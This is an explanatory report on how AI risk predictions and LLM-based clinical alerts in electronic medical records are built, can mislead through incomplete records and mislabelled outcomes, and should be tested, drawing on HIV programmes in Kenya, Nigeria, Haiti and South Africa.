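# Safeguards for AI alerts and risk predictions in electronic medical records in low-resource health systems

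## What are these alerts and risk predictions, and where are they used?

An electronic medical record (EMR) is the software in which a clinic records visits, tests, diagnoses and prescriptions. Many EMRs also provide clinical decision support, meaning warnings, predictions or advice about the patient whose record is open. For years that support came mostly from rules people wrote by hand. Health programmes in several African countries have now added two kinds of artificial intelligence. Machine-learning models use past patients' records to estimate how likely a patient is to have some outcome, such as dropping out of HIV treatment. Large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, review a clinician's notes during the visit and suggest changes. Both make mistakes, and the clinics that use them often have no doctor nearby to notice. Safeguards are the measures that limit the damage: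 testing a tool before clinicians see it, restricting what it may do, explaining its output, supervising its use, monitoring it after launch and settling who is responsible for harm.

### One visit

The following visit is invented, but real Kenyan systems have the functions it describes. A woman brings her 17-month-old son to a busy Nairobi clinic with watery diarrhoea. The clinician types up the complaint and the examination but forgets to enter the boy's temperature and heart rate. A red box appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. This is an alert about the patient being seen, and it is called interruptive because it stops the clinician's work.

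She takes the measurements, finds no dehydration, and prescribes rehydration salts, zinc and the antibiotic metronidazole. A second red box shows a recommendation to drop the metronidazole, because the stool test showed no parasites. Then the mother, who takes HIV drugs, asks about her own refill. The mother's page in the EMR is marked as high risk for treatment interruption, which means missing a scheduled HIV visit or drug pick-up by more than about 28 days. This mark is a risk prediction, since she has not missed a visit or pick-up yet and quite possibly never will.

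The antibiotic episode is a real case from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), which reproduces the notes for a 17-month-old whose clinician removed metronidazole after such a warning. The warning came from AI Consult, the LLM-based decision support tool in the EMR of Penda Health, a private clinic network in and around Nairobi.

The clinician can check in seconds whether the temperature is missing by looking at the record. She can compare the antibiotic advice with the treatment guideline and the child's condition. But she can't check the prediction during the visit, and a 20% risk isn't wrong just because the mother comes on time next month. Somebody has to follow hundreds of patients with similar scores to learn whether the scores are accurate.

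### Rules, trained models and language models

A rule is a condition that a person wrote down. *Patient tracking and retention with Malawi's electronic medical records system* (Msamila and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Malawi's HIV record system. The software lists patients whose appointment date has passed, leaves out anyone who collected drugs within 14 days before or after that date, and shows how many days late each patient is. Health workers give priority to people more than 28 days late. Anyone can see why a patient is on the list, but patients appear there only after they have missed an appointment.

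In 2019 and 2020 Penda built rules into its EMR, in the form of decision trees that reminded clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, but Penda ran other quality work at the same time, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the rules. Their coverage was also limited, because somebody has to write each tree and primary care clinicians see almost every kind of condition.

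To train a model, developers collect past records in which the outcome is already known, and an algorithm, rather than a person, searches for the combination of inputs that best fits that outcome. In logistic regression, the simplest common method, the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*, and calculates the risk as 1 / (1 + e^−z). A total of 0 gives a risk of 50%, and a total of −3 gives about 5%. Nigeria's national HIV record system uses this method to predict treatment interruption. According to OpenHIE's *Predictive model for Interruption in Treatment in Patient Treatment Response Dashboard (Nigeria)* (2023), the developers selected 13 data elements, including age, body weight, viral load, occupation, marital status and time on treatment.

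Friedman, Mwangi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning to improve HIV screening using routine data in Kenya*, apply the procedure at full scale to a model that predicts a positive HIV test. They used 60% of 167,509 tests from 898 facilities to fit the models, 20% to choose among versions and 20% to measure the chosen version's performance. Their best performer, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. It predicted better than logistic regression, but unlike logistic regression, it has no list of weights that shows the reason for a score.

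A trained model of this kind produces a risk score, which estimates how likely a patient is to have a stated outcome within a stated time. Programme staff then choose a threshold, based as much on workload as on the data, and the EMR flags every patient whose score passes it.

LLMs come already trained on general text. Penda wrote a prompt for one, a long set of standing instructions sent with each patient's record, rather than training it on data from its own patients. According to Korom and colleagues, the prompt contains facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, the task, and a definition of each clinical category (such as diagnosis or treatment) with examples of red, yellow and green responses, red being the most serious. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a version in a randomised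 trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in which the model received every structured field and all the free text, except anything that identified the patient.

Users cannot tell from the screen which method produced an alert or prediction. A one-line rule could flag a missing temperature, but at Penda the LLM does it, because its prompt includes examples in which missing vital signs trigger a red alert. The method matters for testing because a rule always gives the same answer for the same record, whereas an LLM's answer can vary. This is presumably why the developers lowered the LLM's randomness setting to 0.1. One Penda clinician still complained that the tool kept changing its approach to a patient's management.

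### From the keyboard to the screen

AI Consult runs during the visit. When the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields (complaint, notes, investigations, diagnosis, medications) and moves to another, the EMR sends the current record to the model, which returns an answer in under three seconds on average.

Kenya's treatment-interruption scores are calculated much further from the clinic, in a national data warehouse. Staff enter the visit in KenyaEMR, the national open-source record system, sometimes from paper. *Mitigation of HIV Treatment Interruption Using Machine Learning, Kenya* (Nyagah, 2025) describes how the data then go in encrypted form to the warehouse, where software cleans them and merges duplicate records of the same person. The model runs there on de-identified data, and the clinic then has to retrieve the scores. *Using KenyaEMR Machine Learning* (KenyaHMIS, 2023)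 instructs a clinician, records officer or data clerk to open the machine-learning page, synchronise the data and press a button to pull the patient scores. The score then appears on the patient's page, and a separate report lists everyone at high risk. Facilities send data to the warehouse monthly, according to Friedman and colleagues, so a score can be based on a record several weeks old.

The same instructions also let staff generate scores inside the clinic's own copy of KenyaEMR. Data for Impact's *Integration of Machine Learning HIV Risk Scoring Model into KenyaEMR* (2022) describes how the software team had already converted its HIV-testing model to a format that runs without an internet connection. Penda's clinics can't use AI Consult when they lose their connection, because both the EMR and the LLM run in the cloud.

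### Clinics with few doctors and unreliable power

Most clinicians who see these outputs are not doctors. In Kenya they are largely clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised year and then diagnose and prescribe independently. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They also note that clinical officers often face hard decisions with no senior colleague to ask. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says her team may see five or six patients an hour. She says an alert about a raised heart rate led her to listen to the chest of a baby who seemed to have a cold, and she heard a murmur she would otherwise have missed.

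The African region has 46% of the health workers it needs, according to WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), while some 943,000 trained workers had no job in 2024. Health workers diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so about one patient in four gets both a correct diagnosis and appropriate treatment. This is a strong reason to want decision support, but the health workers who are supposed to catch the software's mistakes work under the same conditions that produced these figures.

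Tests and equipment run short too. Penda had to adjust AI Consult to stop it recommending investigations that its clinics could not do. iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* reports irregular supplies, poor devices and unreliable connections in a Ugandan pilot where AI interprets fever cases for village health workers. A survey of 112 Kenyan health facilities, *Missed opportunities for digital health data use*, found that 91% used KenyaEMR for HIV care and that eight other systems were also in use, mostly without exchanging data. Interviewees also complained of power cuts, system downtime, staff turnover and the lack of a universal patient identifier. According to Nyagah, the HIV programme now derives such an identifier from the national ID number.

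Even where an EMR works, clinicians may not enter information during the visit. Some Penda clinicians used to write their notes afterwards. By then the patient might already have collected the medicines, so a warning about the prescription could come too late. Penda coached these clinicians to type their notes during the visit.

Foreign donors pay for much of this software. Palladium, the company that supports Kenya's HIV data warehouse and its models, uses money from PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme. In Nigeria, US agencies are among the stakeholders, and partner organisations had to upgrade the servers before the model could run. Few clinics have anyone on site who could retrain a model or notice that it had drifted. A small, grant-funded central team has those skills.

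### Where the tools run

EMR coverage is growing fast, though the published counts measure different things. The Standard's *Kenya shifts to digital health systems* reports more than 4,000 digitised public facilities in Kenya. KenyaHMIS's *TaifaCare* counts 674 live facilities in the rollout of KenyaEMR for general care. In Malawi, 96% of HIV treatment sites had an EMR by mid-2023. Rwanda Ministry of Health's *Key Statistics* reports active use by 65% of health facilities and community health workers. Coverage tends to be further along in HIV care than in other services, which helps explain why the risk scores started there.

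Kenya has built flags for risk of treatment interruption into KenyaEMR, for a programme with about 1.3 million people in care. Nigeria's dashboard, which marks patients green, yellow or red, had reached 22 or 23 states by September 2023. *Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria* (Ogbechie, Fischer Walker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for people who had just started treatment. *Machine Learning to Predict Interruption in Treatment (Mozambique)* (OpenHIE, 2021) describes the Mozambique team's plan for a similar plug-in. LLM review is far less widespread. The best-documented case by far is Penda, which has 16 clinics. In 2024 its clinicians used a first version of AI Consult that they opened when they wanted it, and an automatic version followed in January 2025. In the public sector, *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support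 aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an LLM tool for newborn care at two Kenyan facilities.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which of 1,000 patients will interrupt treatment, flags those whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and waits to see who interrupts it. The numbers are invented.

| | Interrupted treatment | Stayed in treatment | Total |
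|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all patients who have the outcome, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone: 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the outcome, and it is only 40 of 135, about 30%. The four are tied together:

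positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095). A lower threshold would catch some of the 10 missed patients but add to the 95 needless flags.

Calibration is a separate measure of how closely predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. If the model had given the 135 flagged patients an average risk of 30%, it would be well calibrated for that group. If it had given them an average of 60%, the table could be the same, but a clinician who believed the percentage would expect twice as many interruptions as occur. Calibration does not apply to AI Consult's colours because they carry no percentage, but sensitivity and specificity can be calculated once physicians have decided which visits contained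 an error.

### Four ways to fail

The table shows two kinds of failure. The 10 unflagged patients who interrupted treatment are missed cases. LLMs also miss cases. Korom and colleagues describe a visit in which a clinician used a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one. The 95 needless flags are false alarms, which LLMs also raise. One clinician at Penda reported red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting everything and could not keep medicine down.

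A tool may correctly flag that a visit needs attention but be wrong about why or what to do. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the first version of AI Consult and found that it had read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It had also treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which the reviewers counted as an error because Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level.

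Finally, correct advice can still change nothing. A correct interruption flag is useless if nobody phones the patient, and accuracy figures don't measure whether anyone does. In the randomised trial of AI Consult, a panel of Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

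## How do incomplete records mislead a prediction?

Counting missed cases and false alarms requires accurate records of the patient's condition on the day of the score and of what happened to her afterwards. Clinics with paper forms, power cuts and no shared patient number often can't supply either. A mistake about her condition makes her score unreliable, but a mistake about her outcome does more damage because developers use outcomes both to train the model and to test it, so the test can't reveal the error.

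### Blank fields

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. The least harmful reason is chance ("missing completely at random"). For example, the battery in a clinic's scale dies on a Tuesday, and staff weigh nobody that day. Tuesday's patients resemble Wednesday's, so the developers have less data, but the relationship between weight and outcome in the remaining records is still correct.

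Gaps can also depend on something that staff did record. For example, a clinic might skip the tuberculosis questions on its most crowded days, and the EMR holds the number of visits for each day. These gaps are called "missing at random", even though they follow a pattern. A model can allow for the pattern if, on equally crowded days, patients with and without answers are otherwise alike. Gaps are harder to handle when they are "missing not at random", which means they depend on the missing value itself or on something nobody recorded. For example, a woman who has lost so much weight that she is too weak to stand on the scale will have no weight in her record. The data alone can't show whether blanks come from crowding or from weakness, so somebody has to ask the nurses.

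Missing entries in HIV records are clearly not purely random. In Nigeria, Ogbechie and colleagues found that patients with no clinical stage, tuberculosis status or pregnancy status on file at enrolment interrupted treatment more often than patients with those entries. Wu, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up*, studied 115,822 people in Haiti's national HIV data. Marital status was unknown for 51.1% of those who dropped out in the first quarter and for 30.3% of those who stayed. The study's counts imply that about 12% of patients with unknown marital status dropped out, compared with under 6% of the rest. The missing entry doesn't cause patients to leave, but a rushed first interview may both leave the record incomplete and keep the patient from understanding why she should come back. Missing entries also don't always go with dropping out,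 since the Haitian patients who dropped out were slightly more likely to have a phone number on file.

### Late entry and split records

Staff in the Nigerian programme fill in paper forms during the visit and type them up later. *Prevention of adverse HIV treatment outcomes* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Tanzania's HIV database works in much the same way, and the paper's model also relied on periodic downloads. Haiti's clinics should synchronise with the central server every day, but on average 10% of them are more than 10 days behind. A man who collected his drugs last Thursday can therefore look overdue today, and a nurse may spend her airtime calling him when he has three months of tablets at home.

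One person can also have two records. Suppose a woman registers at a second clinic under her married name. Her drug pick-ups continue in the new record while her viral load results remain in the old one. The Haitian model includes an indicator for patients who keep refilling their drugs but have no viral load history, and she would trigger it even though she has had every test. When Guyana's AIDS programme cleaned its national HIV registry in 2025, it found 401 duplicates among 12,824 records, and 1,308 people who had died. Jagnarine and Chalmers (2026), in *Strengthening human immunodeficiency virus surveillance through systematic data cleaning*, point out that matching software can leave duplicates in place if its rules are too strict, or merge two people's records if they are too loose. Merging is more dangerous in clinical care, since one patient's drug allergy or pregnancy can then end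 up in another's record.

### Patients whom the clinic lists as lost

"Lost to follow-up" is an administrative label for someone who hasn't come back and whose whereabouts the clinic doesn't know. It covers people who stopped treatment, people who died and people who now collect the same drugs somewhere else without the first clinic knowing, which researchers call a silent transfer.

The way to find out what happened is to go and look. Etoori, Gomez-Olive and colleagues (2020), in *Outcomes After Being Lost to Follow-up Differ for Pregnant and Postpartum Women*, did so for eight clinics in rural north-eastern South Africa. They began with 1,205 treated patients who appeared to be more than 90 days late. For 188 of them the only problem was that the study's visit database had missed their visits. Fieldworkers then checked the other 1,017 against the national HIV record system, paper files,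 tracing logbooks and household census data, and visited homes where none of that gave an answer. A second paper on the same patients, Etoori, Kabudula and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating clinic transfers among HIV patients considered lost to follow-up*, separates the transfers that the first clinic knew about from the silent ones. Scaled to 1,000 "lost" patients, the results are:

| What had happened | Patients | Had they interrupted treatment? |
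|---|---|---|
| Moved to another clinic, first clinic knew | 178 | Mostly not; the median gap between clinics was 1 day |
| Moved to another clinic silently | 132 | Many had; the median gap was 236 days |
| Back at the same clinic | 221 | Yes, they had been over 90 days late |
| Died | 118 | Often impossible to say |
| Stopped treatment | 74 | Yes |
| Left the area, no sign of treatment elsewhere | 48 | Unknown |
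| Alive, treatment status unknown | 109 | Unknown |
| Not found | 120 | Unknown |

So 310 of the 1,000 had moved to another clinic and 118 were dead. Only 295, the returners and those who had stopped, had certainly interrupted treatment. Silent transfers who moved to another clinic in the study area typically went more than nine months without a recorded visit, so "interrupted" is a fair label for most of them. Those who left the area, often for towns with jobs, had a median gap of 6 days. The label is therefore least accurate for labour migrants who arranged their own care almost without a break.

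A model trained on records that count people who switch clinics as lost to treatment learns, in part, to predict who will switch. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 patients, 500 in a nearby village and 500 in one an hour's walk away. In each village 25 people stop treatment, a true risk of 5%. Another 5 people from the near village and 25 from the far one switch to another clinic without telling anyone and never miss a dose. The EMR now shows 30 lost patients in the near village, or 6%, and 50 in the far one, or 10%. If the model predicts these rates and staff flag everyone above 8%, they flag the whole far village and nobody in the near one. Outreach workers then walk an hour to see people at no extra risk, while nobody contacts the 25 people in the near village who stop treatment. Developers won't notice the error by checking the 10% prediction against other records from the same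 EMR, because those records also show 10%.

Real data show a pattern similar to the invented example. In the South African data, silent transfer was more likely for patients who lived further from the clinic, were aged 18 to 29 or had started treatment with stronger immune systems. In Haiti, 57% of patients who dropped out lived outside the clinic's commune, compared with 45% of those who stayed, and location was among the model's stronger predictors. Distance may make people give up treatment or switch to a closer clinic, and a model can't distinguish between these outcomes if both have the same label.

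Developers know that silent transfers can cause patients to be wrongly labelled as lost. Wu and colleagues removed patients with a documented death or transfer, and their data warehouse merges records across clinics, which should catch some silent transfers. They also looked for later visits by patients labelled lost and found none, but they concede that some labels may still be wrong because of silent transfers. In *Triaging Clients at Risk of Disengagement from HIV Care*, Maskew, Parrott and colleagues (2025) had South African data only on visits to the original clinic, and they acknowledge that care elsewhere would count as a missed visit.

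No single correction factor will work, because the share of "lost" patients who have actually transferred to another clinic varies widely. *Self-transfers and factors associated with successful tracing among persons lost to follow-up* (Ssemwogerere, Kamya and colleagues, 2022) found that 76% of 740 "lost" patients at three public clinics in south-western Uganda had moved themselves to another clinic and 13% had died. Of the movers whom staff interviewed, 27% hadn't known there was a transfer procedure. *Outcomes of Patients Lost to Follow-up in African Antiretroviral Therapy Programs* (Chammartin, Zürcher and colleagues, 2018) pooled tracing data on 7,377 patients in eight countries and estimated that, four years after the last visit, 14.8% had transferred and 21.8% had died. Those patients had mostly started treatment very ill, under older guidelines, so their figures are a poor guide to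 a clinic today. The studies also define "lost" differently, often as about three months late, whereas most interruption models use 28 days. At 28 days, the "lost" group probably includes more people who are simply late.

Wrong labels also cost money. *Who does tracing work for?* (Marri, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) cites a Tanzanian programme in which bringing each patient back to care cost as much as a year of treatment. Of the 2,626 late patients there, 11% had transferred and 7% had died. Sometimes clinic staff already know where the patient is, and only the EMR is out of date. Msamila and colleagues warn that when tracers in Malawi work from printed lists, their findings may never get back into the system.

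### What the usual repairs assume

Dropping incomplete records is the simplest fix, but it is safe only if the patients who remain resemble those removed, and in HIV care they generally don't. The Haitian study included only patients with at least two drug pick-ups, two clinic visits and two viral load results. A Kenyan model in *Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions* required two follow-up visits or pick-ups, and excluded people who interrupted treatment and never returned. Yet 32% of the lost patients in the South African tracing study had been on treatment for three months or less. A model built this way is trained on few of the patients who are lost early, and Wu and colleagues suspect that theirs works better for "data-rich" patients than for new ones.

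Another option is to fill each gap with a single plausible value, most crudely the average. For some fields, Ogbechie and colleagues used nearest neighbours, a method that finds the patients most similar on the other fields and fills in their most common answer. The model then treats the guess as a real measurement. This fails badly when a woman is too weak to stand on the scale, because her weight is filled in from patients who were well enough to be weighed.

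Multiple imputation is more honest about the guessing. Chammartin and colleagues had no CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, for 40.5% of their patients. They created 20 complete versions of the dataset, each with different plausible values in the gaps, ran the analysis on each and pooled the results with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within the versions + (1 + 1/*m*) × variance between the versions

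Here *m* is the number of versions. If the versions differ, the second term grows and the final estimate becomes less certain, as it should. But the method ordinarily assumes that the gaps can be explained by the recorded fields. If the sickest patients have no CD4 count because they were too ill to wait for the blood draw, all 20 versions will be too optimistic. Chammartin and colleagues got similar results from complete records alone, which is mildly reassuring, though both analyses could share the same bias.

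Xie and colleagues instead used decision trees. When a patient's record lacks the value a branch needs, the tree uses a substitute field that sorts other patients in nearly the same way. This works as long as the two fields remain correlated.

The last repair is to treat missing values as their own category, "unknown", instead of guessing them. The Haitian and Kenyan models do this, as does the Nigerian model for tuberculosis status. It often improves accuracy because a blank can help predict the outcome, but scores can shift when recording practices change. Suppose the Haitian ministry makes marital status a required field next year. Patients who would have had a blank, a group with a dropout rate of 12%, now have an entry and look like the group whose rate was under 6%. Their scores fall although nothing about them has changed. If a software update instead hides the field at a clinic, every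 patient there looks riskier. Other predictors would soften both effects, but nobody at the clinic would know why the scores had changed.

A method for filling in missing data that works during training may also be unavailable during a visit. Multiple imputation normally uses the outcome to help fill in missing predictors, but at the visit the outcome hasn't happened yet. Nearest-neighbour imputation needs other patients' data, which a clinic computer may not have. Maskew and colleagues gave clinics two extra months to enter visits before deciding who had missed one. A score calculated during a visit can't wait for late entries, so "months since last visit", one of their model's strongest predictors, will sometimes be wrong for the patient being seen. Developers should therefore test the model on records as they stood on the day of the visit, before gaps were filled or late entries added.

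### What an LLM does with a gap

An LLM reviewing a consultation has only what the clinician typed, and it has no "unknown" category with a measured risk attached. If a note on a coughing child doesn't mention chest indrawing (the inward pull of the lower chest that is a sign of pneumonia), the LLM can't tell whether the clinician looked and saw none or didn't look. It may treat "not recorded" as "absent" and flag no problem. It can also interpret a blank pregnancy field as "not pregnant" just before the clinician chooses a drug. Conversely, it can warn that an examination is missing when the clinician has done it but not yet typed it up.

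When a record is incomplete, LLMs have an advantage over risk scores because they can request the missing information. Penda's prompt uses this for missing vital signs, but a prompt covers only the gaps its writers foresaw. Developers can make gaps easier to identify by having the EMR send the words "not recorded" for every empty field, and by giving clinicians separate choices for present, absent and not checked. They can also test the LLM by deleting one important finding at a time from complete notes and checking whether the LLM requests it or proceeds as if the finding were normal.

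### Safeguards

Required fields are the obvious first step against missing data, but it is easy to require too many. A clerk who can't get past the screen without entering a weight will copy the last one recorded, and a false value is worse than a blank because no later check will catch it. A short list of required fields, each with a "not measured" option and a space for the reason, prevents most of these false entries.

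Behind the form, a simple minimum-data check should run before the model and block the score if required data are missing. For treatment interruption, the required data might be the last visit date, the next appointment, the number of days of drugs dispensed and a recent synchronisation. Developers can choose the fields by removing them and measuring how much the predictions worsen. When Ogbechie and colleagues left out tuberculosis, pregnancy and breastfeeding status but kept facility information, sensitivity fell from 81% to 62%. Blanks in the omitted fields were themselves informative, and losing them may explain some of the drop, so the test should separate patients with real entries from patients marked "missing".

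If a record fails the check, the screen should read "not enough information to assess". It must not show a low score or a blank space, which a busy clinician will take to mean low risk. Patients whose records fail the check are often at higher risk than average, so the message needs to come with a task, such as asking the patient the missing questions or having a counsellor judge the risk without the model. The list of essential fields also has to be short. A Haitian tool that required marital status would give no score to 32% of patients, including 51% of those who later dropped out. If the message appears for a large share of a clinic's patients, the clinic needs help improving its records before it starts using a model.

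Every score should show the date the software calculated it and the date of the newest data it used. In KenyaEMR, the summary page may at first be empty or show the last update from the national warehouse, according to KenyaHMIS's 2023 instructions. Staff still start the scoring by hand, according to KenyaHMIS's *Setup IIT ML Model on Docker* (2026), so a patient who has returned since the last run may still be flagged.

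Correcting wrong labels requires a patient identifier that works across clinics. South Africa's Western Cape province uses one in all its public health services, and *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* describes how the province's data centre used it to look for later visits by young patients whom HIV clinics had lost track of. In tuberculosis care, *Lessons from a systematic tracing process* reports that tracers in Cape Town failed to find 107 people at home, and that the linked data later showed 77 of them were in care. Where no such identifier exists, laboratory results can partly replace it. For *Attrition from Care Among Men Initiating ART in Male-Only Clinics*, researchers in Khayelitsha searched the national laboratory system by hand and reclassified a lost patient as a transfer if they found a viral load result from any primary care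 clinic within a year of the last visit. An identifier won't help with patients who register under another name because they fear being recognised, and linking HIV records across clinics could let more people see those records.

Much of the correction is clerical work that needs no new technology. In the South African tracing study, the team resolved 895 cases, 536 of them through ordinary record review and 53 through the extra tracing. A programme could do that review before it trains a model.

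Finally, developers should report accuracy separately for clinics with poor records, because a tool can have an acceptable national average and still fail at the sites furthest behind on data entry. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained on all 373 Tanzanian sites did worse at their two pilot clinics than a model trained on those clinics' own data. *Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models* reports external validation, a basic test on data from elsewhere, for only two of 12 HIV models. But clinics with the worst records also have the worst labels, so their accuracy figures are the least trustworthy. The remedy is to trace a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients at those clinics and score the model against what happened to them. The Ugandan team, working mainly by phone, established what had happened to 87% of its 740 patients.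 Tracing should start early, since Chammartin and colleagues found that the longer a programme waited, the more patients it failed to find.

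## How should a risk score be tested before clinicians see it?

Once a programme has corrected its outcome labels as well as it can and trained a model, its developers need to decide whether nurses should see the scores. The simplest tests need only the records of patients who were kept out of the training. More demanding tests need data from later dates, from other clinics and finally from patients who are in care now.

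### Ranking patients

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who later interrupt treatment than to patients who don't. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who interrupted treatment had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who stayed.

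For example, suppose two patients with scores of 30% and 8% interrupted treatment, and three with scores of 20%, 5% and 4% stayed. Pairing each patient who interrupted treatment with each who stayed gives six pairs. The model ranks all but one correctly (the 8% against the 20%), so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

*Evaluating predictive performance, validity, and applicability of machine learning models*, a 2025 systematic review by Williams Kwarah and colleagues, covers nine studies with 12 models that predict HIV treatment interruption. The mean AUC was 0.668, which means that, given one patient who interrupts treatment and one who doesn't, a typical model assigns the higher risk to the first about two times in three. Kwarah and colleagues describe this as moderate in the abstract, but they also cite a scale that rates anything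 below 0.7 as poor.

Some newer models have much higher figures. Wu and colleagues report an AUC of 0.896 in Haiti for predictions three months ahead. *Use of machine learning in predicting continuity of HIV treatment* (Ijaiya, Troncoso and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.843 for four Nigerian states. *Prediction of First and Multiple Antiretroviral Therapy Interruptions* (Salami, Koech and colleagues, 2026), a study in Kenya, used the concordance index, which is closely related to the AUC but also accounts for who interrupts treatment first. South African models remain near the review's average, including those of Maskew and colleagues and the one in *Historical visit attendance as predictor of treatment interruption* (Esra, Carstens and colleagues, 2023).

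| Model | Patients | AUC or concordance | Base rate in the test | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Haiti, 3 months ahead | 115,822 | 0.896 | 7.7% | 33% |
| Wu and colleagues, Haiti, 12 months ahead | 115,822 | 0.822 | 12.2% | 30% |
| Ijaiya and colleagues, Nigeria | 41,394 | 0.843 | 34% | 66% |
| Salami and colleagues, Kenya, first interruption | 621,115 | 0.81 | not comparable | not reported |
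| Esra and colleagues, South Africa | 191,162 | 0.697 | 10% | 18% |
| Maskew and colleagues, South Africa | 463,418 | 0.688 | 11% | 18% |

Most of a risk model's flags can be wrong even when its AUC is high. Given one patient who leaves care and one who stays, the Haitian model gives the higher risk score to the one who leaves nine times in ten. Yet two-thirds of the patients it flagged stayed in care, because patients who stay outnumber those who leave by 12 to 1.

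The AUC can also be misleadingly high because of leakage, where a predictor contains information from after the moment of prediction. In the Kenyan data, patients with a previous missed appointment had about a third of other patients' risk of a first interruption. A likelier explanation than a protective effect is that patients who stay in care for years have more appointments to miss, so the variable partly measures how long they stayed. If so, some of the model's accuracy would vanish in a clinic, where nobody knows yet how long a patient will stay. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by fixing one date, 1 May 2024, and using only earlier records as predictors.

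Another cause is putting the same person in both the training and the test data. Maskew and colleagues refitted their model on data from two clinical trials with 1,193 patients. The training set included visits by 872 of them and the test set included visits by 668, so at least 347 were in both. The test therefore partly measured how well the model predicts the behaviour of people it was trained on. Ijaiya and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a patient's visits in the same set.

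### Checking the percentages

A model can rank patients well and still give every one of them the wrong risk. Halving all the scores, for example, would not change the ranking or the AUC. Calibration therefore needs its own test. The simplest is to sort patients by score, divide them into ten equal groups, and compare each group's average predicted risk with the share of its patients who interrupted treatment.

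In the Haitian results, predicted risk was too high for the patients with the highest scores, the group that matters most. Every patient in the top tenth had a predicted risk above 71.7%, but only 46% of them dropped out. In the top hundredth, every score was above 95.5%, but 77% of patients dropped out.

Wu and colleagues summarise calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted risk and the outcome (1 for dropping out, 0 for staying). Lower is better. Their chosen model scored 0.102 at three months, whereas giving every patient the base rate of 7.7% would have scored 0.077 × 0.923 = 0.071. The model's predicted percentages were therefore worse than the base rate alone, despite its excellent ranking of patients.

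A common training technique probably explains the inflated scores. When few patients drop out, a model can be right more than 90% of the time by predicting that everyone will stay. To prevent this, developers either give the dropouts extra weight, as in Haiti, or train on an artificial mix in which half the visits end in an interruption, as both South African teams did. The model then predicts risks for a population where interruption is far more common than in reality. If 10% of visits actually end in an interruption, training on a half-and-half mix multiplies the odds by nine, so a patient with the average risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) gets a score of 50% (odds of 1 to 1).

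The inflation doesn't change how patients are ranked. Esra and colleagues flag scores above 50%, which in practice means roughly everyone at above-average risk, a reasonable group to flag. The harm comes when a nurse sees "50%" on the screen and takes it as the patient's actual risk. Developers can correct the scores by dividing the odds by the factor that inflated them, or by fitting a small logistic regression that converts raw scores to observed risks in an unbalanced sample. A programme can also leave percentages off the screen. Maskew and colleagues sorted visits into green (50%), yellow (40%) and red (10%) groups. About 26% of the red visits preceded an interruption, compared with 13% of the yellow ones. A nurse can use a statement like "about one in four patients marked red will interrupt treatment", provided someone checks that it's true locally.

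Few developers have tested calibration. Kwarah and colleagues credit three of the 12 models with a calibration measure, but the measure they list is the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and does not measure calibration. Their table therefore shows no calibration measure for any of the 12 models. Salami and colleagues don't report calibration either. Fentie, Kassa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for lost to follow-up*, used a calibration plot for their Ethiopian model, an ordinary logistic regression. However, they had only 432 patients from one town, and chance can strongly affect a plot drawn from so few people.

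### Later dates and other clinics

All 12 models in the review had some internal validation, meaning a test on patients from the same dataset. Usually the developers set aside a random share of the records for this. The test shows whether the model has memorised its training data. It can't show how well the model will work next year or in another district, because the test patients attended the same clinics in the same years, and the same clerks typed up their visits. The review reports two externally validated models in one passage and three in another.

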